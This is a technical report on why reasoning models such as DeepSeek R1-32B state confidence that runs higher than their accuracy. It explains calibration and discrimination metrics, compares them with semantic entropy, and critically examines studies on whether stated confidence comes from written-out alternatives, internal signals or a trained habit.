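# Verbalised confidence in reasoning models: why stated certainty runs too high and where it comes from

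## How a model states its confidence and how that statement is scored

Verbalised confidence is the probability of being right that a language model states in its own output, either as a number such as "95%" or as a phrase such as "highly likely". Users often have no quick way to check a model's answer, and a stated probability is one of the easiest warnings to get. It takes only a few extra words of output and works with commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. However, these probabilities tend to be too high. Models often state 90% or 95% confidence in answers that turn out wrong far more than one time in ten.

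In a typical exchange from *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a model which British town or city the Fitzwilliam Museum is in, and it correctly answered Cambridge, with a confidence of 95%. The confidence is harder to score than the answer, which is either right or wrong. If the model's stated confidence is accurate, about 95 in 100 of the answers it gives with 95% confidence should be correct. A single question therefore cannot show whether the 95% is too high or too low. A study needs many questions with known answers and a rule for comparing the stated confidence with the results.

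### Tokens, sampling and chains of thought

A model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one and adds it to the text, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. Near 0 it almost always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. Ten replies to the same question at temperature 1 will differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Podolak and Verma used a temperature of 0.1 when they wanted a stated confidence, to keep long outputs on topic, and 1.0 when they wanted a range of different answers.

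A model produces its confidence figure by sampling tokens, as it does the rest of its output, and nothing forces a stated "95" to match how often the model would give the same answer again. Podolak and Verma cite an earlier observation by Xiong and colleagues that a model may give answer A with 100% confidence in one sample and answer B with 95% in the next, although the two probabilities cannot both be correct.

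One could use the model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these probabilities apply to the next token, while the user wants to know how confident the model is in its answer. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris" gives each first token only 50%, even though all of its probability is on the same answer.

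A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, usually between markers that separate it from the reply. In these chains, the model tries out alternatives, checks results and revises earlier steps. In the museum example, the model starts from London, moves to Cambridge because of the university, then considers Oxford and rejects it because Oxford's museum is the Ashmolean.

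All this takes test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, which is usually counted in generated tokens. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning model it describes averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, averaged 711 tokens of output on the same set.

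### DeepSeek R1 and R1-32B

Much of the early evidence on stated confidence in reasoning models concerns "R1", a name that can mean either the full DeepSeek R1 or a smaller model derived from it. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released the full model and six smaller ones on 20 January 2025. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. The smaller model relevant here, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B for short), has 32 billion.

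They were also trained in different ways. Full R1 got its reasoning mainly from reinforcement learning, in which the model made 16 attempts at each question, each attempt earned a reward, and training made the better-rewarded kind of attempt more likely. On mathematics, code and logic, the main reward was for a correct final answer, and lesser ones covered things such as format and consistent language. Other stages added example solutions for the model to imitate and, towards the end, rewards for helpful and harmless replies. None of the rewards that *DeepSeek-R1* lists scores a stated probability. The rule that checks answers gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence.

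The developers made R1-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B, an existing open model, to imitate about 800,000 sample texts, a procedure called distillation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the project transferred R1's outputs into smaller standard models this way and did not run reinforcement learning on them directly. About 600,000 of the samples were worked reasoning problems, generated by an intermediate version of R1 and filtered to keep only those that ended in a correct answer. R1-32B therefore learned to reason almost entirely from chains that reached correct answers, which could plausibly encourage high confidence, though *DeepSeek-R1* does not test this.

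The student, R1-32B, is a strong model for its size. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it solves 72.6% of problems at a single attempt, against 79.8% for full R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. When the team that built R1 applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B without distillation, the resulting model solved only 47.0% of the AIME problems. Findings about R1-32B may not hold for R1, because R1-32B has about a twentieth of the parameters, and so less room for facts, and was never rewarded for correct answers. Podolak and Verma ran all their main experiments on R1-32B, even where they write only "DeepSeek".

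### Three orders of answer and confidence

A model's stated confidence can only draw on what the model has processed before it writes the number, so the order of the output matters. Studies use three orders.

| Format | Order of the output | Text already written when the number appears | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer then confidence | Answer, number | The question and a short answer | Whether this answer is right |
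| Reasoning, then answer, then confidence | Chain of thought, answer, number | The question, the working and the answer | Whether this answer is right, given the working |
| Confidence before answering | Number, chain of thought, answer | The question alone | Whether the model will get the question right |

In answer-then-confidence prompting, the model gives an answer immediately followed by a confidence number in the same response. Podolak and Verma told the model that users would rely on the number, asked it to be honest and precise, and added, "Try not to overestimate your confidence." They required a final answer in one brief sentence, followed by a percentage between 0% and 100%.

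The reasoning condition used the same instructions with a different token budget. With a budget of zero, the software closed the chain of thought at once, and the model wrote about 15 tokens in total. With a larger budget, the software let the chain run, and if the model tried to stop early, the software appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. The museum reply came from one of these longer runs.

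Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, use a more structured version of the reasoning-first order. Their prompt asks the model to work out an answer, then reason separately about how sure it is, and finally choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Several models, including R1-32B, rarely took the second step on their own, so the researchers forced it by inserting a prompt into the reasoning chain.

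Confidence stated before the chain of thought measures something different from confidence stated after the answer, as Finlay and colleagues explain. Let x be the question, z the chain of thought and y the answer. Confidence stated before thinking estimates P(correct | x), the chance of success averaged over all the chains and answers the model might produce. Confidence stated at the end estimates P(correct | x, z, y), the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, the ideal early estimate is 70% on every attempt. The ideal late estimate would be near 100% on the seven correct attempts and near 0% on the three incorrect ones, if the error can be detected from the chain of thought.

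The gap between early and late numbers is smaller in practice than this ideal suggests. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on 1,800 questions per subject area. The late number was better in nearly all settings, but usually by a modest amount, and the gains were largest in mathematics.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given at that confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the stated numbers rank right answers above wrong ones, however high or low the numbers are. A model can have one without the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 95% confidence each time and gets six right. Stating 60% each time would have made it calibrated on these questions, but identical numbers still wouldn't rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

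Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here all ten answers fall in one bin, so ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. Zero would be perfect.

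The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Each of the six right answers contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each of the four wrong ones contributes (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which gives an average of 0.3625.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

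If the model states 60% confidence in every answer instead of 95%, ECE drops to 0, because 60% of the answers are right. The Brier score falls to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5, since the model still gives right and wrong answers the same number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that a constant equal to overall accuracy gives a perfect ECE but no information about which answers to doubt.

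Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be overconfident. If the model states 95% on its six right answers and 94% on its four wrong ones, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but its average stated confidence is 94.6% while its accuracy is only 60%.

| Stated confidence (six right, four wrong) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
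| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the right answers, 94% on the wrong ones | 0.346 | 0.355 | 1.0 |

(The last ECE assumes that both values fall in the same bin, as they do with ten equal bins.)

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model always states confidence p and its accuracy is a, the score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures miscalibration. In the first row, p is 0.95 and a is 0.6, so the score is 0.1225 + 0.24. Lowering the stated confidence to 60% removes the first term, but the 0.24 remains as long as the model states the same confidence for every answer.

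The level of confidence is easier to correct than discrimination. If a model's stated confidence is always 35 points too high, anyone with a set of marked answers can find the gap and subtract it. No such correction can rank answers that were all given the same confidence. Discrimination is also more useful for studying where the stated number comes from, because a number that separates right answers from wrong ones must be based on some information about the answer or the question.

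AUROC can also mislead. Yoon and colleagues found that on multiple-choice mathematics a non-reasoning model, GLM-4, had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart (0.681 against 0.633) but a worse Brier score (0.256 against 0.216). They traced such reversals to the answer options. Non-reasoning models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they picked the nearest one. These two confidence levels, prompted by the test format, were enough to rank correct answers above incorrect ones reasonably well.

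Authors also use these terms loosely. Podolak and Verma use "calibration" throughout for what they measure with AUROC, which this report treats as a measure of discrimination. They show overconfidence separately, by reporting average confidence on right and on wrong answers.

### Semantic entropy and self-consistency

Researchers can gauge a model's uncertainty without asking it for a number by putting the same question to it several times and checking whether the answers agree. Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread across the groups, called semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in *Nature* in June 2024.

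Take the museum question again, with invented results. First, sample ten answers at a temperature high enough to let them vary. Second, group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Cambridge" and "It's in Cambridge" form one group. A second language model usually makes this judgement. Say that seven answers amount to Cambridge, two to Oxford and one to London. Third, turn the groups into shares, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and compute their Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

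−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30 nats.

Kuhn and colleagues originally calculated semantic entropy by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences in each group, rather than by counting answers. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94, and grouping the first two as the same answer lowers it to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the version that uses each group's share of the answers. They needed it for GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well. Across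 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

The grouping step can go wrong. One question in that study asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The procedure treated these as different answers, so the model looked uncertain even though the answers differed only in precision.

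Self-consistency, a simpler measure related to entropy, is the share of sampled answers that agree with the chosen answer. In the example it is 0.7. Unlike entropy, it ignores how the other answers are distributed. Self-consistency is 0.7 for both a split of 7 and 3 and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but entropy is 0.61 nats for the first and 0.94 for the second. Taking the most common of many sampled answers, known as a majority vote, also raises accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it raises full R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%.

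Self-consistency lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability, so ECE and the Brier score apply to it directly. Semantic entropy is not on a probability scale, and converting a value such as 0.80 nats into a percentage requires further fitting. Comparisons between semantic entropy and verbalised confidence therefore usually use AUROC, which needs only a ranking. Neither sampling measure detects a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

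### Missing knowledge and open questions

Sampled answers can disagree because the model lacks the fact or because the question has several correct answers. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more information would remove it. In contrast, a model asked to name an English city with a university museum may alternate between Cambridge and Oxford and be right every time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which extra knowledge would not reduce.

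Semantic entropy rises in both cases, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish between them. Verbalised confidence, taken literally, should fall only in the sotorasib case. For the open question, a model could justifiably answer "Oxford, 99%" even if its samples were evenly split between two answers. This difference is often not visible in test sets because their questions have one accepted answer. NonambigQA, one of the sets used by Yoon and colleagues, consists of questions chosen because they are unambiguous. Disagreement between samples on such questions mostly means missing knowledge, but users' own questions may be ambiguous.

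### Three views of where the number comes from

Researchers can score a stated confidence quite precisely, but they still disagree about what produces it. Podolak and Verma defend the self-sampling view, that the number is reliable only when it summarises alternatives the model has already written out. On the internal-readout view, the number reflects an evaluation already present in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Finlay and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models do encode something about their own correctness there, even when their replies fail to show it. On the learned-habit view, the number mostly reflects a trained tendency to state high values. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that three off-the-shelf reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and that the numbers clustered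 at the top of the scale even when the answers were wrong.

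## The view that verbalised confidence summarises alternatives the model has written out

The best experimental case for the self-sampling view comes from Podolak and Verma, who asked whether R1-32B can report its confidence straight away or must first write out some of the answers it might give. Under their "intrinsic latent variable" hypothesis, which is the internal-readout view, the model has a hidden state that tracks its uncertainty and can report that state as a percentage. Under the self-sampling hypothesis, the model has no reliable hidden source to draw on. It can state a trustworthy number only after exploring its range of possible answers, much as semantic entropy is estimated by drawing many samples.

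If R1-32B can read out a hidden state, its stated confidence should be useful immediately after a short answer. If instead it depends on self-sampling, its stated confidence should be nearly worthless without reasoning and improve as the chain of thought gets longer. It should also do about as well as semantic entropy when both methods use the same number of tokens. A second model that reads only the chain should be able to predict R1-32B's stated confidence, since on this view the chain contains everything that determines it.

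### Questions, budgets and samples

Podolak and Verma drew 310 questions at random from five public test sets and discarded 40 that could not stand alone, such as those that referred to a figure. The remaining 270 included 99 from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and 26 from the 2024 AIME. The factual questions came mostly from the quiz set TriviaQA (66), SimpleQA (40), and MMLU (39), a set of exam questions from which they removed the multiple-choice options. They labelled 134 questions as needing mathematical reasoning and about 126 as needing only factual recall.

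The questions vary a lot in difficulty. One asks what sort of life-threatening illness anaphylaxis is, and another asks in what year Augustus De Morgan published an article called "Trochoidal Curve" in the *Penny Cyclopaedia*. This mixture raises the AUROC of any confidence measure that separates easy questions from hard ones, so the AUROCs below would probably be lower on a more uniform set.

The researchers used budget forcing, a technique from Muennighoff and colleagues that cuts the reasoning chain off at a token budget or prolongs it with "Wait". Budgets ran from zero to about 3,500 tokens, with three runs at each setting.

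Budget forcing lets the experimenter choose the length of the chain, which would otherwise depend on the question. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that the natural length of a chain predicts errors about as well as verbalised confidence does. With a fixed budget every chain is about equally long, so R1-32B's stated confidence can't simply come from treating a long chain as a sign of a hard question. The number of "Wait"s may still carry some information about the chain's natural length, though, because more are added when the model would otherwise stop early.

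To measure semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten short answers to each question, each written without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grouped these answers by meaning, and the researchers took the method's answer from the largest group. GPT-4o-mini also marked all the answers by comparing each one with the test set's reference answer.

### Confidence with and without reasoning

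With no reasoning, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 over all the questions, barely better than guessing. Reasoning for 100 to 500 tokens raised it to 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones.

The gain on mathematics is easy to explain without self-sampling, because a model that works through a problem does better and has some working to check. Fact retrieval is a cleaner test, because reasoning cannot give R1-32B a date it never learned, and it produced the strongest result in the study. Accuracy on the factual questions barely changed, from 51% without reasoning to 53% after about 220 tokens, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, which means the model's confidence became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

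The rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 is also too large to attribute to chance. Podolak and Verma's error ranges come from repeated runs on the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from which questions were sampled. By the usual approximation, with 126 questions that uncertainty is about ±0.07 around 0.84 and about ±0.09 around 0.66.

But the same arithmetic weakens part of their argument. R1-32B's AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions is clearly above 0.5, so its stated confidence carried some information about correctness before it had written out any alternatives. The overall AUROC of 0.56 is lower than the score on either factual questions or mathematics (0.59), which can happen because it also compares right answers in one domain with wrong answers in the other. The published accuracies imply that the model ordered only about half of these mixed pairs correctly. Without working,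 it was right on 51% of the factual questions but only 27% of the mathematical ones, and much of the near-random overall result comes from its stated confidence not reflecting that difference.

The model was still badly overconfident after reasoning. If 63% of answers are right at an average confidence of 95% and the rest are wrong at 80%, the average stated confidence is about 89%, which is 26 points above accuracy. Podolak and Verma write that longer reasoning "effectively mitigates" overconfidence and improves calibration, but they track AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the stated numbers are. Their evidence shows a large gain in this discrimination and a modest one in calibration.

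### Semantic entropy at the same budget

Measuring semantic entropy with ten sampled answers uses about 218 tokens per question, fourteen times as many as one short answer with a confidence score. Podolak and Verma suspected that this extra computation explained why semantic entropy had performed well, so they compared it with verbalised confidence given after about 200 tokens of reasoning.

| Questions | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
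|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | Verbalised confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Verbalised confidence, 200-token budget | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| | Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Fact retrieval | Verbalised confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | Verbalised confidence, 200-token budget | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Verbalised confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
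| | Verbalised confidence, 200-token budget | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

They conclude that test-time compute is the decisive factor and the choice of method is secondary. The results on factual questions are consistent with this, since the remaining gap of 0.05 is within the sampling error for a set this small. But on the full set, going from 15 tokens to 223 raised the AUROC of verbalised confidence by 0.16, and switching to semantic entropy at the same token count added another 0.16. On these figures, the method mattered as much as the extra tokens. On mathematics, verbalised confidence came close to semantic entropy only at 3,500 tokens, about fifteen times as many as semantic entropy used.

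Another problem with the comparison is that the two methods score different answers. Semantic entropy is measured on answers that R1-32B gave without any working, and only a quarter of those are right on mathematics. The model's answers vary between samples when it guesses at a competition problem but stay the same when it can do a simple sum immediately, so right and wrong answers are easy to separate. After 200 tokens of reasoning, more than half of the answers are right, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. The difference between 0.73 and 0.86 could therefore come from the answers as much as from the confidence measures.

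A fairer test would score both methods on answers the model had reasoned about. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) sampled complete reasoned answers from three reasoning models on 17 tasks. There, agreement between samples was initially worse than verbalised confidence at discrimination, the reverse of the order in the table.

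In mathematics, the 200-token budget would also often stop R1-32B in the middle of a calculation, since full R1 uses thousands of tokens on an AIME problem. If the model lowers its confidence because it hasn't finished, it is responding sensibly to its chain but not summarising alternative answers.

Podolak and Verma cite a rise in verbalised confidence's AUROC "from near-random 0.56 ROCAUC to 0.88" as a sign that the model has no latent uncertainty information to use. The 0.88 needs correcting, because in their table it is the score for semantic entropy. For verbalised confidence on the full set, they report 0.72 at the 200-token budget, 0.80 by 500 tokens and 0.851 at about 3,400. The 0.88 may be a slip or a high point on their plotted curve. The rise is large either way, but the inference they draw from it has other weaknesses.

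### The reader experiment

If the chain of thought holds all the information behind the stated number, another model should be able to recover that information by reading the chain. Podolak and Verma used GPT-4o-mini as the reader, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the whole 3,400-token chain and lists the candidate answers.
2. The researchers label the candidates A, B, C and so on, and add an option for "none" or "unknown".
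3. GPT-4o-mini names, with a single letter, the candidate that R1-32B is most likely to give as its final answer. The probabilities it assigns to the letters form a distribution over the candidates.
4. The entropy of that distribution serves as the reader's uncertainty score.

In the paper's illustration, R1-32B is asked where Charles Babbage was born. Its chain starts with Cambridge, considers London, returns to Cambridge, and ends with Cambridge at 80% confidence. The reader gives Cambridge 90% and London 10%, an entropy of 0.47 bits (like nats, but with base-2 logarithms). Babbage was most likely born in London, so the reader reproduces R1-32B's mistake along with its confidence, as the experiment requires.

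When the reader was given no reasoning, its scores were only weakly related to R1-32B's. As it was given more of the chain, the agreement grew and both scores became better at identifying wrong answers. At about 3,400 tokens, the AUROC was 0.851 for R1-32B's own confidence and 0.841 for the reader's entropy, and the absolute rank correlation between them was 0.57. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost the entire confidence signal is accessible in the chain.

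The stated confidence quite plausibly depends on the written reasoning. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that distilled versions of R1 consistently attend to their preceding reasoning when they write an answer, and that small changes to the activations of the reasoning text could flip the final output. That work concerns answers, but a model that writes a confidence figure a few tokens later has access to the same text.

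"Almost the entire signal" is a much stronger claim, and a rank correlation of 0.57 does not support it, because the two scores then share only about a third of the variance in their rankings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Two measures can have the same AUROC and still assign low confidence to different answers.

Part of the disagreement could come from rounding, because models use few distinct numbers when they state confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B, another model of this size, stated only eight different values on a set of film-review sentences, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Ties like these limit a rank correlation, but with half the answers tied at one value it could still reach about 0.9, well above 0.57. A more informative test would check whether R1-32B's number still predicts correctness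 once the reader's score is known. If it does, the number contains information that the reader could not find in the chain.

The reader may also have drawn on its own knowledge. A chain usually restates the question near the start, so the reader can tell an obscure question from an easy one without any information about R1-32B's uncertainty. The reader improved as it saw more of the chain, so the chain contributed something, but the experiment doesn't separate that contribution from the contribution of the reader's knowledge.

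In the version that Podolak and Verma published at a workshop in November 2025, the abstract no longer mentions the reader but still includes the conclusion that reliable confidence requires exploration.

### Alternatives or talk about confidence

Even a perfect reader could be relying on the model's remarks about its own confidence rather than counting the alternatives in the chain. The system prompt told R1-32B to keep re-evaluating its confidence while it reasoned, and added, "Reason not only about the final answer, but also about your confidence." The model had no room to do this with a budget of zero, but it did with a larger one. In the chain about the Fitzwilliam Museum, it wrote "I'm pretty confident about that" and gave reasons why its confidence was high.

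The experiment therefore changes both the alternatives in the text and the explicit assessments of confidence at once. If the assessments account for most of the effect, the results fit the internal-readout view just as well, since the model could be stating an existing internal estimate of certainty as it reasons and then copying it into the final number. A further experiment could separate the two by comparing chains that list rival answers without commenting on confidence with chains that comment on confidence but name no rivals.

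The museum chain also shows that a chain of thought is very different from a statistical sample. The model names London, Cambridge, Oxford, Manchester and Birmingham, and ends at 95% confidence. Ten independent samples spread over five cities would mean high uncertainty, but the model mentions most of these cities only to reject them, and it supports Cambridge with associated facts, such as the university's ownership of museums. The 95% reflects the outcome of that argument. At a temperature of 0.1, rival answers come up mostly because the model's reasoning raises them or because the software has just inserted "Wait", and seldom because of a random draw.

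Yoon and colleagues give an example from the same R1-32B. They interrupted its chain of thought at successive points on a question about an Athenian reformer and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The model correctly answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence rose and fell as the chain discussed Solon and Pericles. If the confidence measured only how often the model would give the same answer, it should have moved less. One example is weak evidence, but it fits a looser version of the self-sampling view, in which the model weighs the alternatives it has discussed, better than a strict version in which it estimates the frequencies of its own answers.

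If writing out alternatives mattered most, a format that requires them should help noticeably. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tested such a format, in which the model writes a probability for each possible answer. One comparison used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model separately with this format and with a single confidence number. The full distribution had a slightly worse AUROC than the single number on the medical set MedQA (0.652 against 0.664) and a slightly better one on the general set MMLU-Pro (0.639 against 0.633). Its Brier score was also worse on MedQA and better on MMLU-Pro. A small trained model is very different from R1-32B, but the effect on discrimination is tiny next to the jump from 0.66 to 0.84.

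### What a poor report says about an internal signal

Podolak and Verma infer from the weak numbers without reasoning that "there is no latent uncertainty information available for the model". This does not follow, because a model can have such information and fail to report it. Their own setup could cause this, since sampling at temperature 0.1 raises each token's probability to the tenth power and then rescales. If the model gives 9 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40% as the first digit of its confidence, it will write 9 about 98% of the time. On another question it might split 95% to 5% and also write 9, so the output would not show that its probabilities differed. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* found that weighting the stated digits by their token probabilities recovers useful information of this kind.

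There is also direct evidence of unreported signals. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of distilled R1 models, including R1-32B, to predict whether the models' answers were correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found confidence information stored near the answer before the model states a number. Podolak and Verma come close to conceding the point in their limitations section, where they describe the task ahead as exposing "the uncertainty already latent in these models".

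Their results better support a narrower claim, that R1-32B cannot express its uncertainty as a usable number right after a short answer. Even this claim is tentative, because a zero budget is unusual for a model trained mostly on long worked solutions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) interrupted distilled R1 models and made them answer at once. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse than a classifier using its activations, probably because the interruption put it in a situation unlike its training. The 32-billion-parameter model's forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain. Interruption could likewise explain some of the deficit in the zero-budget condition.

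The two hypotheses leave out a third, that training has simply taught R1-32B to write "95%" after a short answer. Its AUROC without reasoning would then be near 0.5 whether or not it has any information about its own correctness. Podolak and Verma mention in passing that the model might be recalling similar training examples or just guessing, but they tested neither possibility. Evidence against immediate readout therefore supports this learned-habit view as much as self-sampling, at least in the condition without reasoning. The learned-habit view has more difficulty explaining the improvement from reasoning on factual questions.

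### How far the result extends

Podolak and Verma acknowledge that they studied one model and a small set of questions, but they expect any language model that writes one token at a time to face the same bottleneck. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, that other reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. Both findings can be true, because overconfidence concerns how high the stated confidence is, while the gains on R1-32B were mostly in how well its confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Together, though, they make it unsafe to assume that more reasoning fixes the problem in general.

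The experiments also departed from the usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1*, which recommend a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text, and advise against a system prompt. The experiments used temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 and put all the instructions in a system prompt. Nobody knows whether these settings helped or hurt verbalised confidence relative to semantic entropy.

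Podolak and Verma acknowledge that they have not explained why semantic entropy keeps its lead on most of the reasoning-heavy questions. They suggest that some ways of exploring possible answers are more efficient than others, and that models might learn to explore in a more structured way. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that compute matters and the method does not, but it is probably the better interpretation of their table.

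Most of these objections don't affect their practical point. People ask a model for a percentage because it is quick and takes only about 15 tokens, including the answer. On R1-32B, however, percentages obtained this way were almost useless for identifying which answers to doubt. They became informative only after the model had used at least ten times as many tokens. With that many tokens, a user could instead have drawn ten short samples and computed their semantic entropy, which on these questions ranked the model's short answers better than its stated confidence ranked the reasoned ones. But reasoning also improved accuracy on mathematics, where 56% of answers were right, compared with 25% for semantic entropy's majority answer.

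## The view that verbalised confidence reads an internal judgement of the answer

Podolak and Verma judged R1-32B only by what it wrote. Other researchers have looked inside models for an evaluation of the answer that the stated confidence might reflect. The internal-readout view requires such an evaluation to exist. On this view, a model can report its confidence without first writing out alternatives, though the report may be wrong.

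### Early evidence of self-evaluation

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early test of this idea on models built at Anthropic. They sampled an answer from the model, then prompted it with the question and that proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. But P(True) was poorly calibrated, and mostly near 50%, unless the prompt included solved examples.

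Their other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know", judged from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. On new TriviaQA questions, this output separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. It transferred only partly to GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where it scored 0.624. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Much of what P(IK) measures may therefore be how hard a question is for any model.

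One of their results supports the self-sampling view instead. P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the model was given five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. These samples were independent, unlike the alternatives in a chain of thought.

P(True) is a token probability and P(IK) comes from an added component, so neither is verbalised confidence. The researchers also tried having the model write a percentage, but dropped this when early experiments didn't bring the gains they had hoped for. Their work shows that models hold usable information about their own correctness, but not whether a model uses that information when it writes "95%".

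### Two questions about the stated rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Dharshan Kumaran and five colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether a model computes its confidence only when prompted for a rating, or evaluates the answer earlier and stores the result. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, mainly used questions from TriviaQA and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that isn't a reasoning model.

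Research on human and animal decisions offers two accounts of what a confidence rating consists of. On a first-order account, the signal that produces the answer also produces the confidence, so a language model's stated confidence would restate the answer's token probabilities. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe this process as equivalent to inferring how well another person has performed. The second-order account would explain how people can notice a slip, such as pressing the wrong key, as soon as they make it.

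The prompt gives Gemma a question and the answer it gave earlier, followed by a newline and instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and Gemma then writes its rating. The newline after the answer and the final colon are the tokens that matter most in the experiments.

Gemma passes each token through 62 layers, each of which updates the token's list of 5,376 activations. Tokens get information from one another through attention, which lets a token draw on earlier text but not later text. The request for a rating comes after the newline, so it cannot affect the newline's activations. If those activations contain an evaluation of the answer, Gemma made it before the request.

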